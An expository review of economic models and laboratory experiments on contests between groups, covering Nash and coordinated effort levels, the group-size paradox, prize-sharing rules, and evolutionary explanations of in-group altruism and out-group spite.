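# How contests between groups select for loyalty, hostility and wasteful conflict spending

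## What a contest between groups is and how overspending is measured

A group contest is a competition in which members of each group put in effort to raise their group's chance of winning a prize, and nobody gets that effort back, whoever wins. The effort can be money, time or physical danger, and unlike ordinary work, it only changes each group's chance of winning. *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015), a review of laboratory experiments, gives as examples wars between countries, rivalry between political parties, team sports, team incentives inside firms, and rent-seeking, the economists' term for spending resources to obtain a favour, usually from a government, rather than to produce anything. Another example, from *Contests over Public Goods* (Leininger, 2002), is the competition between Bonn and Berlin to be the capital of reunified Germany.

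The losses can be large. *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2007) cites an estimate from when the American telecommunications regulator gave out mobile-phone licences by lottery. Applicants spent about 400 million dollars filing for licences worth about one billion, and this spending created no new licences. Contests between groups also create a conflict within each group, because every member wants the group to win but would prefer that others contribute the resources.

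### Two groups and a lottery

Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg (1990), in *Rent-seeking for pure public goods*, set out the basic model. The version with two equal groups, which Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, use, is the easiest to work with. Each group has n members. Everyone decides at the same moment, and separately, how much effort x to put in, and a unit of effort costs its owner one unit of payoff. Efforts within a group add up. Write X for the total of one's own group and Y for the total of the rival group. One's own group then wins with probability

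p = X / (X + Y),

or one half if nobody spends anything. This is a lottery contest, also called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock. Effort works like lottery tickets: a group that holds 60% of the tickets wins 60% of the time, and no amount of spending makes victory certain while the other side holds a ticket. (In an all-pay auction, the other form common in experiments, the bigger spender always wins.) Konrad and Morath point out that p can equally stand for the share of the prize that a group carries off. For people who care only about their expected payoff the two readings come to the same thing.

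Each member of the winning group receives Q, and the losers receive nothing. If Q stays the same however many members there are, the prize is a public-good prize. A wage rise won by a strike is the example that Abbink and colleagues use: the workers who stayed at their desks get it too. A private prize, by contrast, is a fixed sum that the winners have to divide, and there Q depends on the size of the group and on the sharing rule. With a public-good prize, a member's expected payoff is

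Q · X / (X + Y) − x.

All members of a group have the first term in common, but only the member who contributes bears the second. Members are therefore tempted to free-ride, which means sharing in the group's prize while leaving the effort to others.

### The Nash level

The Nash equilibrium is the standard way to predict how much members would spend if each cared only about their own payoff. It is a set of choices where no player would gain by changing only their own.

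A small extra unit of effort raises the group's chance of winning by Y/(X + Y)². The member values winning at Q and pays 1 for the unit, so she stops adding effort when

Q · Y / (X + Y)² = 1.

A member of the rival group stops adding spending when Q · X / (X + Y)² = 1. Both conditions hold only if X = Y, which reduces them to Q/(4X) = 1. Each group therefore spends **Q/4** in total, which is the Nash level.

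The group's total spending, Q/4, does not depend on the number of members, n. Leininger explains that when a new member contributes, the existing members cut their contributions by exactly as much. The equations determine the group's total but not how members split it. If they split it equally, each pays Q/(4n), but one member could pay the whole Q/4 and the rest nothing, and still nobody would gain by changing their contribution. So neither a free-rider nor an unusually generous member is evidence against the theory, as long as the group's total matches the prediction.

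Spending of Q/4 is small when the prize is worth Q to each of many people. Katz and colleagues thought the amounts were so small that governments were more likely to provide public goods because of votes than because of lobbying by the public.

### The coordinated level, and zero

Now let each group act as one player that wants the largest total gain for its members. A win is worth nQ to the group, not Q, and the group pays for all of its effort. Its payoff is nQ · X/(X + Y) − X, and the condition for stopping becomes

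nQ · Y / (X + Y)² = 1.

When both groups do this, X = Y again, and each group spends **nQ/4**, the coordinated level, which is n times the Nash level. The difference between the two levels measures the free-riding problem. A self-interested member counts only one n-th of what her effort is worth to her group, so the group puts in one n-th of the coordinated effort.

Taken together, the members of the two groups receive nQ whatever anyone does, because one group will always win. Their joint payoff is nQ − X − Y, which is highest when X and Y are both zero and a coin toss decides the winner. Every unit of effort is therefore a loss to the two groups combined. But zero effort is not stable, because if nobody else spends anything, a single member can win the prize for her group with certainty by putting in a tiny amount of effort.

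*Intergroup conflict*, Bornstein's survey of experimental games between teams, distinguishes the same three levels of interest: individual, group and collective. In this model, the spending that best serves each is Q/4, nQ/4 and zero, respectively.

### An example with four members

Let n = 4 and Q = 100. The prize is worth 400 to whichever group wins it.

| Situation | Effort per group | Effort per member | Expected payoff per member | Both groups' effort as a share of the 400 |
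|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody spends | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| Both groups at the Nash level | 25 | 6.25 | 43.75 | 12.5% |
| One group coordinated, the other not | 64 against 16 | 16 against 4 | 64 against 16 | 20% |
| Both groups at the coordinated level | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% |

At the Nash level, each member spends 6.25 for an even chance of winning 100, so the expected payoff is 43.75. At the coordinated level, each member spends four times as much, 25, but the chance of winning is still even because both groups have raised their effort equally. The expected payoff therefore falls to 25.

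The third row shows why both groups might coordinate anyway. If one group solves its free-riding problem and the other does not, the stopping conditions give total spending of 64 and 16. The coordinated group wins 80% of the time, and its members expect 64 each, while members of the other group expect 16. A group's members are therefore better off coordinating whatever the rival does (64 instead of 43.75, or 25 instead of 16), yet both groups do worse when both coordinate than when neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma between groups. Free-riding hurts a group that faces a coordinated rival, but when both groups have the problem, it limits their spending against each other.

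Coordination has to be enforced. If everyone is spending 25 and one member stops, her group's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 43%, but she saves 25, so her expected payoff rises from 25 to nearly 43. Cheikbossian (2012), in *The collective action problem*, analyses one possible means of enforcement, in which two groups meet repeatedly and a lapse returns the members to the Nash level of spending.

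### Too much by which yardstick?

Researchers who run these contests in the laboratory commonly report over-expenditure, which *Let's (not) escalate this! Leadership and communication in a group contest* (2026) calls an "over-investment problem". They usually measure it against the Nash level, as Sheremeta does when stating his review's main finding. Here, "overspending" also means effort above the Nash level, unless another benchmark is named.

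Suppose that each group in the example spends 60. That is 2.4 times the Nash level but 40% less than each group would spend if it acted as one, so a leader who wanted the group to win would still think its members were contributing too little. For the eight people together, all 120 units are waste. These statements are consistent because each uses a different benchmark, and a claim that groups "fight too hard" has no definite meaning unless it specifies one.

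The contest of Abbink and colleagues is the same example in larger units. Teams of four competed, and every member of the winning team received 1,000 points. The Nash level was 250 points a team, and the coordinated level, by the formula above, was 1,000. A team that spent 500 points therefore spent twice what was predicted for self-interested players, but half of what a team acting as a single player would have spent. Groups can also exceed the coordinated level, which is four times the Nash level here. Sheremeta reports that groups of four spent up to five times the Nash level even in contests where members could not punish free-riders.

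It might seem that overspending could be a sensible reply to a rival who overspends. For a self-interested member it is not. If the rival group spends 60, the stopping condition tells her to want a total of only about 17 from her own group, less than the 25 she would want against a rival at the Nash level. At a rival total of 100 she should want nothing. A group that acts as one has the opposite incentive: against 60 it should spend about 95. So when people answer high spending with high spending, narrow self-interest is a poor explanation, and something like concern for the group, or hostility to the other one, becomes more plausible. (They may also simply be making mistakes.)

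Another common measure is rent dissipation, the total spent by both sides divided by the value of the prize, shown in the last column of the table. *Public Goods, Rent Dissipation, and Candidate Competition* shows that when the prize is a public good, total spending stays below the average stake of a single contender. In the example, total spending is 50 and the stake is 100. Early writers on rent-seeking had assumed that contestants would spend the full value of the prize. Dissipation figures need care because they depend on the prize's value as well as on spending. At the Nash level, two individuals waste 50% of their prize and two teams of four waste 12.5%, though each side spends the same amount, because the prize is worth four times as much to a team.

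### Altruism, spite and parochialism

Effort above the Nash level means that somebody is putting in more than their own expected gain justifies. One family of explanations is based on what people want for others. In-group altruism is a willingness to sacrifice some of one's own payoff to benefit members of one's own group. Out-group spite is a willingness to make such a sacrifice to lower the payoff of members of another group. Parochialism is partiality towards one's own group. Parochial altruism combines altruism inside the group with hostility to outsiders, so that a person makes sacrifices to fight outsiders for the group's benefit.

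Konrad and Morath turn the first two into numbers. A member in their model maximises

own payoff + a · (sum of group-mates' payoffs) − s · (sum of rivals' payoffs),

where a is the weight of altruism and s the weight of spite. If everybody has the same weights, each group's total effort is

(Q/4) · (1 + a(n − 1) + sn).

When a = s = 0, the formula gives the Nash level. When a = 1 and s = 0, members value each group-mate's payoff as their own, and the formula gives the coordinated level, nQ/4. Fighting therefore increases with altruism. *Intergroup Conflict with Intragroup Altruism* (2018) likewise finds that altruism within a group makes the conflict more intense.

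Konrad and Morath allow only values of s from zero upwards, but the algebra also works below zero, where a member wishes the rivals well. Someone who gives all eight people equal weight has a = 1 and s = −1, so the bracket is 1 + (n − 1) − n = 0 and she spends nothing. Altruism therefore raises conflict spending when it is limited to the member's own group, which is called parochialism, but not when it extends equally to the rivals.

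Someone who observes only how much a group spends cannot tell whether its members are altruistic toward their own side or spiteful toward the other. In the example, a group's total is 25 · (1 + 3a + 4s), so the group spends 100 if its members are fully altruistic and have no spite (a = 1, s = 0), and also if they have no altruism and a spite of three quarters (a = 0, s = 3/4).

### Why selection makes this puzzling

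Adding such motives to the model does not explain where they come from. An evolutionary explanation must show that the behaviour is stable. Behaviour is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, once everyone adopts it, no rare alternative, called a mutant, can displace it. Players don't need to calculate anything, because behaviour that earns a higher payoff spreads by inheritance, learning or imitation. In a small population, this test differs from the one for a Nash equilibrium. Leininger explains that a player in a Nash equilibrium compares her payoff after a change with her own payoff before it, whereas evolutionary success depends on how her payoff after the change compares with what the others then get. A level of effort that meets one condition may therefore not meet the other.

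If the two groups of four start at the Nash level and one member raises her spending to 25, her share of the coordinated level, while the other seven stay at 6.25, her group's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 64%. Each of her three group-mates gains 13.6, each of the four rivals loses 13.6, and she herself loses 5.1. She now expects 38.6, while her group-mates expect 57.4. If payoffs decide who leaves descendants or finds imitators, people who spend as she does should become rarer and those who spend like her group-mates should become more common. It is then unclear why selection would ever favour effort above the individual optimum, but she has also moved ahead of her rivals, who now expect only 30.1.

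## How the prize, the sharing rule and group size determine effort

The best level of effort for an individual depends on whether the prize is public or private, how the winners divide it, and how many people each group has. The dispute over group size is the oldest. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests".

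The group-size paradox is the claim that smaller groups can beat larger ones. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, find two reasons behind it. One member's idleness makes less difference to the result in a large group, and if the winners have to divide the prize, each gets a smaller piece. They also quote an older illustration from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. If a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one man, he will fight hard for it and they will resist weakly, so it will probably pass.

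Members of larger groups each tend to do less, but a contest depends on the group's total effort. Ten people who each give half as much as the members of a group of three still outspend it. A larger group spends less in total only if individual effort falls proportionally faster than group size rises.

### Public-good prizes

With a public-good prize and linear costs, meaning that every unit of effort costs its owner the same as the last, individual effort is inversely proportional to group size. In the model of Katz and colleagues, a group of three and a group of five each spend Q/4 in total, so each wins half the time. The larger group therefore has neither a handicap nor an advantage in winning. Its members are still better off, because more of them share the same total spending. If Q is 100 and members split the spending evenly, each contributes 5 in the group of five and 8.3 in the group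 of three.

### Private prizes

Suppose instead that the winners divide a fixed sum V equally. A member of group A, which has n_A members, receives V/n_A if her group wins. She stops adding effort when

(V/n_A) · Y / (X + Y)² = 1,

where X is group A's total effort and Y is group B's. A member of group B stops when (V/n_B) · X / (X + Y)² = 1. Dividing one condition by the other gives X/Y = n_B/n_A, so group A wins with probability

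p = n_B / (n_A + n_B).

Each group's chance of winning equals the other group's share of all the people involved, so three people facing five win 62.5% of the time. This is the paradox, and it arises because members of the larger group each have less to gain: if V is 300, a win is worth 60 to each of the five and 100 to each of the three. The derivation does not assume that large groups are worse at organising themselves or at spotting idlers.

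Equal sharing gives idle members as much as active ones. Under proportional sharing, a winner's portion of the prize matches her portion of the group's effort, x/X, and her expected payoff becomes

V · X/(X + Y) · x/X − x = V · x/(X + Y) − x.

Her group's total cancels out, leaving the payoff of a single person in a lottery against everybody else, team-mates included, so it makes no difference to her which group she is in. With N people across the two groups, each spends V(N − 1)/N², and each group's chance of winning is proportional to its size. A group of five now beats a group of three 62.5% of the time, the reverse of the result under equal sharing.

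Proportional sharing removes free-riding, but in the contest of three against five it raises total spending from one eighth of the prize to seven eighths. If each group acted as one player, each would spend a quarter of the prize, for a total of half. Proportional sharing pushes both groups above this level because members also compete with their team-mates for shares.

Many arrangements fall between the two. Sheremeta uses a rule from Nitzan (1991) in which the winners share a fraction α of the prize equally and the rest in proportion to effort, so α = 1 means fully equal sharing and α = 0 means fully proportional sharing. If both groups use the same α and costs are linear, the stopping conditions give group A a winning probability of

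α − (2α − 1) · n_A/(n_A + n_B).

The smaller group is more likely to win only when the winners share more than half of the prize equally. When they share exactly half of it equally, both groups are equally likely to win, whatever their sizes, and each spends V/4, the amount it would spend if its members coordinated.

*Prize Sharing in Collective Contests*, by Nitzan and Ueda, analyses groups that choose their own sharing rule and whose members decide on their effort without seeing the rival group's rule. It also describes earlier models with no agreed rule, in which the winning group's members then compete with each other for the prize. If that second contest is a lottery among n winners, each can expect V/n² after subtracting the effort they spend on it, so larger groups are at a greater disadvantage. A group of three would then beat a group of five about 74% of the time.

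### Rising costs of effort

All of these results assume linear costs. Esteban and Ray drop this assumption. Suppose that effort x costs its owner an amount proportional to x^(1+k). The number k measures how steeply the cost of an extra unit rises: k = 0 gives linear costs, and k = 1 gives quadratic costs, where doubling one's effort also doubles the cost of the next unit. With a private prize and equal sharing, the stopping conditions now give

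X/Y = (n_B/n_A)^((1 − k)/(1 + k)).

At k = 0, the result is the paradox again. At k = 1, the exponent is zero, so the odds are even, and above k = 1 the larger group is more likely to win. A large group benefits from spreading the work, since forty people can each give an hour far more easily than one person can give forty hours.

The predictions for five people facing three are as follows.

| Prize and sharing rule | Cost of effort | Larger group's chance of winning |
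|---|---|---|
| Private, winners fight again over it | Linear | 26% |
| Private, equal sharing | Linear | 37.5% |
| Private, equal sharing | Quadratic | 50% |
| Private, equal sharing | Cubic (k = 2) | 54% |
| Private, half equal and half proportional | Linear | 50% |
| Private, proportional sharing | Linear | 62.5% |
| Public good | Linear | 50% |
| Public good | Quadratic | 56% |

Esteban and Ray also allow prizes that are partly public and partly private. A 10% tariff protects every domestic producer equally however many there are, whereas the beneficiaries have to divide an extra billion dollars for Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people. Write θ for the public part's share of what a member receives from a win. Esteban and Ray prove that a larger group has at least as good a chance as a smaller one whenever

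θ ≥ 1 − k.

If k is one half, for example, the condition θ ≥ 1 − k holds when at least half of a member's benefit is public. As a group grows, the private part of the prize is divided among more members, so θ, the public share of each member's benefit, rises and the condition becomes easier to meet. The smaller group is the favourite at every size only when costs are linear and at least part of the prize is private, or when the prize is entirely private and k is below 1. The same condition applies whether one compares two groups in a single contest or one group before and after it gains members.

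How steeply the burden of contributing rises is an empirical question, which Esteban and Ray address with plausible arguments rather than measurements. They argue that time gets scarcer as people give more of it, and that few people can borrow without limit to pay for lobbying. They expect poorer people, who mostly contribute time, to form broad lobbies over matters such as job training, and richer people, who can contribute money, to form narrow ones over matters such as tariffs. They also argue that "divide and conquer" would make little sense as advice if splitting an opponent into small groups made it more effective.

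Esteban and Ray prove that when the prize is wholly private, members of larger groups have lower expected payoffs than members of smaller ones, even if costs rise so steeply that the larger group is more likely to win. Someone choosing which group to join might therefore sensibly prefer the smaller group, even when it is more likely to lose. When the prize is wholly public, members of larger groups do better.

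### When efforts do not simply add up

In all of these models a group's strength is the sum of its members' efforts, so one member's effort can replace another's. Sheremeta's general model also covers weakest-effort contests, in which a group performs only as well as its least active member. It includes best-effort contests too, where only the highest effort in the group counts, as when a firm enters the best of several designs for a prize.

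If a group's performance depends on its weakest effort, members no longer gain by free-riding, because anyone who does less than her team-mates lowers the whole group's performance. Any effort beyond theirs is wasted. For a public-good prize worth Q to each member, both groups can settle at Q/4 per member. In the earlier example, with Q = 100 and four members, that is 25 each, the same as in a fully coordinated group. But members can also get stuck at a lower level, because nobody gains by raising her own effort alone. They need confidence that the others will match them, so talking can help a great deal.

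If only the highest effort in each group counts, one member can spend Q/4 while the others do nothing, and any smaller contribution from another member is wasted. The members then have to settle who makes the effort.

In a 2011 experiment described in his review, Sheremeta compared contests in which a group's efforts added up, only its weakest effort counted, or only its best effort counted. Each group had one strong player, who valued the prize more highly, and two weaker ones. Group effort was highest when efforts added up. Free-riding almost disappeared when the weakest effort counted, and the strong players made most of the effort when only the best counted. In the contests where free-riding was possible, the strong players sometimes earned less than their weaker team-mates. All the contests used equal sharing and linear costs, so it remains open whether the ranking would hold under a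 different rule.

### Three against five in the laboratory

*Solving Public Good Problems in Competition Between Equal and Unequal Size Groups* (Rapoport and Bornstein, 1989) reported the first experiment on group size, in which 48 groups each played once. Members decided privately whether to contribute, and could not contribute a partial amount. According to Sheremeta, when three people faced five, members of the larger group contributed less on average, but their group was still more likely to win. This is only weak evidence against Olson, because the prize was a pure public good, so winning was worth as much to each member of the larger group as to each member of the smaller one.

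In Zhang (2016), *Communication in Asymmetric Group Competition over Public Goods*, a group of three and a group of five competed for a private prize of 18 tokens. The winners shared it equally, so a win was worth 6 tokens to each member of the small group and 3.6 to each member of the large one. Each person could contribute one token or keep it, and the group with more contributors won. The game has more than one equilibrium. In one, the large group loses 81% of the time, and in another it wins 67% of the time, although members of the small group are more likely to contribute in both.

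They did so in the experiment too, though the difference was statistically weak: 64% of the time against 56%. The large group won 57% of the contests, tied 26% and lost 17.5%. When members could exchange messages first, the large group's share of wins rose to 88%. A single person with five tokens beat a single person with three about as often (86%), which suggests that the large group had been held back mostly by poor coordination. Its advantage came partly from the experiment's design, since four tokens guaranteed a win against a group that had only three.

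*Public Good Provision in Inter-team Conflicts* (Kugler, Rapoport and Pazy, 2009) is the clearest test that lets players vary how much they contribute. Over 80 rounds, 96 students at the University of Arizona each received 40 points a round and chose how many to contribute. The computer reshuffled them into teams of three and five every round, so nobody could build a reputation. The winning team shared 150 points, equally in half of the sessions and in proportion to contributions in the other half.

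The prize was not the only return on a contribution. Each point contributed also gave half a point to every member of the team, including the contributor, win or lose. A point therefore cost its owner only half a point, and the predictions are those for a prize of 300 in an ordinary contest. (Sheremeta's summary mentions only the 150, which on its own would halve the predicted efforts.)

| Sharing rule and team | Predicted points per member | Actual points per member |
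|---|---|---|
| Equal, three members | 7.8 | 16.8 |
| Equal, five members | 2.8 | 17.4 |
| Proportional, three members | 32.8 | 25.0 |
| Proportional, five members | 32.8 | 31.2 |

Proportional sharing raised contributions, as predicted. Sheremeta counts two other experiments that compare the rules directly, and both had similar results. In a more extreme comparison, Kiss, Rosa-Garcia and Zhukova (2022), in *Group contest in a coopetitive setup*, gave the largest shares of the prize to the members who had contributed least, and participants made less effort than under equal sharing.

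The prediction about group size failed. Under equal sharing, the large team of five should have won 37.5% of the time, but average contributions imply about 63%. Members of the small team contributed about twice the Nash level and members of the large team about six times, with no sign of convergence over the 80 rounds. Under proportional sharing, nobody overspent on average. The statistical tests deserve some caution because each rule had only three separate cohorts, and Kugler and colleagues treated the players within them as independent.

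Their conclusion that everyone earned much less than predicted should be set aside. Their predicted payoffs for equal sharing total 915 points a round, and even if all eight players had contributed everything they had, they would have earned 830 between them, about 9% less.

### Why the larger groups won

Sheremeta concludes that larger groups were more likely to win in every experiment on group size he reviewed, including the one-against-four contests of Abbink and colleagues. But most of these experiments did not test the paradox in the setting where it is strongest. With a public-good prize and linear costs, the model of Katz and colleagues predicts even odds, so a win for the larger group contradicts that model but provides little evidence about private prizes. The equal-sharing sessions of Kugler and colleagues are the main case in which theory clearly gave the small group better odds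 and the large group won.

People in those sessions reacted little to the size of their team. Everyone played in both a small and a large team, and those who contributed a lot in one also did so in the other (the correlation was 0.76). If people contribute about the same amount whatever their team's size, the larger team wins because it has more contributors.

Mistakes might produce the same pattern. Nobody can contribute less than zero, so when the prediction is only 2.8 points, errors mostly raise contributions, and they do so most where the prediction is lowest. People choosing at random between 0 and 40 would average 20 points, not far from the 17 observed, and would give the team of five a 62.5% chance of winning. But pure randomness cannot fully explain the results, because contributions responded to the sharing rule and individuals were consistent across roles.

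In an ordinary contest with linear costs, in-group altruism is not enough to make the larger group the favourite. If a member of a group of n gives each team-mate's payoff a weight a, between 0 and 1, winning an equally shared prize V is worth V · (a + (1 − a)/n) to her. Raising a reduces the larger group's disadvantage, but the odds only become even at a = 1.

Kugler and colleagues used a different design, in which each point contributed also gave half a point to every team-mate, and a member of the large team had four team-mates rather than two. Adding this to the stopping conditions, an altruism weight of about 0.18 gives contributions of 16.4 and 17.1 under equal sharing, very close to the actual 16.8 and 17.4. But under proportional sharing, the same weight fits poorly, because it implies that everyone should contribute all 40 points. Either the close fit under equal sharing is a coincidence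 or people care more about team-mates with whom they share equally. Kugler and colleagues favour something like the second explanation, suggesting that equal sharing draws attention to the team, while proportional sharing draws it to the individual.

A cleaner test would drop the internal return and give both teams the same total budget, because here the larger team had 200 points to spend and the smaller one had 120. I expect the larger team's advantage would shrink, but it is hard to guess by how much.

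Being in a group may also affect whether a contest happens. In *Do groups fight more* (Ke, Morath and Seelos, 2023), people chose between fighting over resources and taking an outside option, in contests of one against one, two against two and two against one. They chose to fight more often when they were part of a group, even though the expected monetary gain from fighting was the same in every version.

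## How selection can favour in-group altruism and out-group spite in contests

The students who contributed about as much in a team of five as in a team of three do not seem to have been calculating their own expected gain. Selection may have given them another motive. A member who spends above the Nash level lowers her payoff relative to her team-mates but raises it relative to her rivals, and Konrad and Morath show that in a small population the gain relative to rivals can slightly outweigh the loss relative to team-mates.

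### Getting ahead of the average

They use a definition of stability that Mark Schaffer published in 1988 for populations of limited size. Suppose everybody behaves the same way except one mutant. The mutant's behaviour spreads if her payoff is higher than the average payoff of all the others, and the common behaviour is stable if no mutant can achieve that. In a very large population, one person barely affects the average, so she can get ahead only by raising her own payoff. In a small one, she can also get ahead by lowering everyone else's.

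In Konrad and Morath's model, the population consists of the 2n people in the two competing groups. When a mutant's extra effort raises her group's chance of winning, each of her n − 1 team-mates gains as much from it as she does, without making the effort. Each of the n rivals loses the same amount. Since she has one more rival than team-mates, the team-mates' gains and the rivals' losses cancel except for one rival's loss, which accounts for the model's whole result.

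In the earlier example of four against four, suppose that one member raises her effort from the Nash level of 6.25 to 10. Her group's chance of winning rises from 50% to 53.5%, but her own expected payoff falls by 0.26 to 43.49. Her three team-mates gain 3.49 each and her four rivals lose 3.49 each, so the seven others lose 3.49 in total, or 0.50 on average. Because she loses less than the others do on average, her behaviour should spread. The member who raised her effort to 25 expected 38.6, less than the others' average of 41.8, so her behaviour should not spread.

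To find the stable amount, suppose that everybody spends z except the mutant, who spends x. Let p be her group's chance of winning. Her lead over the average of the others is

pQ − x − [(n − 1)pQ + n(1 − p)Q] / (2n − 1) + z.

Collecting the terms that contain p turns this into

[2n/(2n − 1)] · pQ − x + a constant.

This has the same form as the payoff of a self-interested player, except that the prize is worth 2n/(2n − 1) times as much. The stable effort is therefore the Nash level multiplied by that ratio. Each group spends (Q/4) · 2n/(2n − 1) in total, and each member spends

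**z = Q / (2(2n − 1)).**

In the example, that is 7.14 each instead of 6.25. A free-rider does better than her own team-mates, but she cannot invade at this level because her expected payoff is below the average of everyone else's. If one member stops contributing, her group's chance of winning drops to 43% and her expected payoff stays at 42.86. Her team-mates' payoffs fall to 35.7, but those of the four rivals rise to 50, which brings the average of the others to 43.9.

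The ratio 2n/(2n − 1) is 2 when n = 1. Two individuals each spend half of the prize, together using up all of it, as early writers on rent-seeking had assumed. With four members a side, spending exceeds the Nash level by 14%, and with fifty, by 1%. The ratio is the same for public-good and private prizes because the sharing rule affects only Q. As groups grow, a group's total spending on a public-good prize approaches Q/4 from above. Its total spending on a private prize that the winners share equally approaches zero, because Q shrinks.

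### From selected actions to selected preferences

In the models so far, selection acts directly on effort, as if each person were born with a fixed level of it. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced an alternative, the indirect evolutionary approach, in which selection acts on preferences. People choose the effort that best satisfies their preferences, but only their material payoff (the prize less the cost of effort) determines whether those preferences spread. A person may enjoy seeing her team win, for example, but that enjoyment isn't part of her material payoff.

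Konrad and Morath describe preferences by the two weights from the basic model, altruism a towards each team-mate and spite s towards each rival. Players cannot see each other's weights, but each player's best effort depends on what the others do. Konrad and Morath therefore assume that a player believes everyone else has the same preferences as she does, which they call a robust belief. This belief is correct whenever the population is uniform. A mutant who holds it is mistaken, but she cannot discover this from experience because the contest happens only once. Konrad and Morath get the same stable preferences when the mutant knows the majority's preferences.

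With these beliefs, each person spends Q/(4n) · (1 + a(n − 1) + sn). The preferences are stable if they lead people to spend exactly the stable amount, which requires

1 + a(n − 1) + sn = 2n/(2n − 1).

Solving for a gives

**a = 1/((2n − 1)(n − 1)) − ns/(n − 1).**

The stable combinations of altruism (a) and spite (s) lie on a straight line, which for groups of four is a = 1/21 − 4s/3. Without spite, the stable level of altruism is 1/21, which means that a member would give up one unit of her own payoff only if her team-mates gained more than 21 units between them. Without altruism, the stable level of spite is 1/28. Half of each (a = 1/42 and s = 1/56) is also stable.

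Altruism and spite can replace each other because a player decides only how much effort to spend. Effort that raises her group's chance of winning helps each team-mate as much as it hurts each rival. If she becomes fonder of her team-mates, she will therefore spend more than the stable amount unless her hostility to the rivals falls. Spite has a slightly stronger effect than altruism because it applies to n rivals, while altruism applies to n − 1 team-mates.

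| Members per group | Stable effort as a multiple of the Nash level | Altruism needed without spite | Spite needed without altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | (no team-mates) | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 1/21 | 1/28 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1/171 | 1/190 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 1/4,851 | 1/4,950 |

The weights shrink much faster than the excess effort does, because a member's effort in a large group affects many people, and even a tiny concern for each of them adds up.

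### The result fixes effort, not motive

Two people at different points on the line spend the same and earn the same, so selection favours neither. Konrad and Morath offer their result as an evolutionary explanation of in-group favouritism combined with hostility to outsiders. That combination is stable, but the same line also includes people who are kind to their own group and indifferent to the other, and people who dislike the other group without caring about their own.

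Konrad and Morath allow only weights of zero or more, but the line extends to negative weights. If a may be negative, then in groups of four a person who begrudges all seven others equally, with a weight of 1/7 on each, also spends exactly the stable amount. She shows no favouritism. Her preferences are Schaffer's criterion taken as a personal goal, since she wants to be ahead of the average. If s may be negative, the line also includes someone who values each team-mate's payoff as much as her own and each rival's payoff at five sevenths of her own. It would be odd to call her spiteful, but she spends exactly the same amount.

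The model therefore supports a prediction of effort 14% above the Nash level in groups of four. Whether this extra effort expresses in-group favouritism depends on which preferences the modeller allows at the start. Since spending alone cannot reveal the motive, a test has to give people at least two options, such as one that helps their own group without affecting the other group and one that harms the other group without helping their own.

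### Whose payoffs count in the comparison

A more serious limitation is that the two groups make up the whole population. If there are instead N people in total, playing in several separate contests, and success depends on doing better than the average of all the others, the same algebra gives a stable effort of N/(N − 1) times the Nash level. With ten simultaneous contests of four against four, N is 80 and the excess over the Nash level falls from 14% to 1.3%. A large excess therefore requires the entire set of people who compete for descendants or imitators to be small, not just each group.

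It also matters who within that set competes with whom. Konrad and Morath weigh all the others equally, which in groups of four gives the rivals four sevenths of the weight. More generally, if the rivals have a weight of w in the comparison and the team-mates have the rest, the mutant's lead is 2w · pQ − x plus a constant, and each group's stable total is

2w · Q/4.

If success is measured only against rivals, groups spend twice the Nash level, whatever their size. If it is measured only against team-mates, nobody spends anything, because a contribution raises every team-mate's prize equally but only the contributor bears the cost. Spending crosses the Nash level at w = 1/2. People often copy and court those they live among and compete with them for status. Where this is the main form of competition, selection on relative success pushes effort below the Nash level. Whether selection favours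 fighting or shirking therefore depends on whom people mainly compete with, which the contest itself does not determine.

The mechanism requires little else. Konrad and Morath point out that reshuffling everybody into new groups after every contest would not change the result. Relatives need not end up in the same group. Unlike in models of selection through war, no group has to die out or replace another.

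Nation-states may fit the assumption of a small population better than individuals do. In *Evolutionary determinants of war*, Konrad and Morath (2013) apply Schaffer's definition to small sets of players, such as the countries of one region, which can either accept a peaceful division of resources or fight. The stable preferences lead them to reject some divisions that they would accept in a Nash equilibrium, because a settlement can leave a country better off than a war would but too far behind its neighbour. This is evolution in the strict sense only if countries that fall behind disappear or copy the preferences of those ahead, which would rarely happen with so few countries.

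Another problem is that the model adds only 14% to spending for groups of four, whereas some groups of that size in Sheremeta's review spent up to five times the Nash level. Konrad and Morath also predict that altruism and spite fade as groups grow, which they describe as a testable hypothesis. Kugler and colleagues found no sign of this in their experiment, where members of the larger team overspent by the larger multiple under equal sharing. However, the experiment is an imperfect test because it used unequal teams and an internal return.

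Selection is also weak. In a population of eight at the Nash level, even the best-placed mutant leads the others by only about 0.24 on average, in a contest where each winner receives 100 and each loser receives nothing. Luck will usually outweigh a lead of that size unless success accumulates over a great many contests.

### When others can see what a player wants

In most earlier work on the evolution of altruism, players can see each other's preferences. An unusual preference can then also benefit its holder by changing what other people do. If rivals back down when they see that someone is devoted to her team, she may gain more from her devotion than she loses. Konrad and Morath deliberately exclude this effect because they consider it a strong assumption that people can observe one another's preferences.

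Eaton, Eswaran and Oxoby (2011) argue in *Us and 'Them'* that people distinguish insiders from outsiders because doing so helps them survive. In their model, players from a very large population meet at random in two groups of two, can see one another's preferences, and compete as groups for a common resource. Members then spend further effort turning what their group has seized into goods they can consume. Konrad and Morath note that altruism can develop in one of these activities and spite in the other, so the two motives need not be substitutes. The stable preferences put a positive weight on the team-mate's payoff and a negative weight on outsiders' payoffs, the combination known as parochial altruism.

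That conclusion comes from numerical simulations. Cheikbossian's (2019) *Evolutionarily stable in-group altruism in intergroup conflict* notes that Eaton and colleagues could not prove that stable preferences exist in their model. It is therefore hard to tell which features of the model produce the altruism, or how far the result would hold if they changed.

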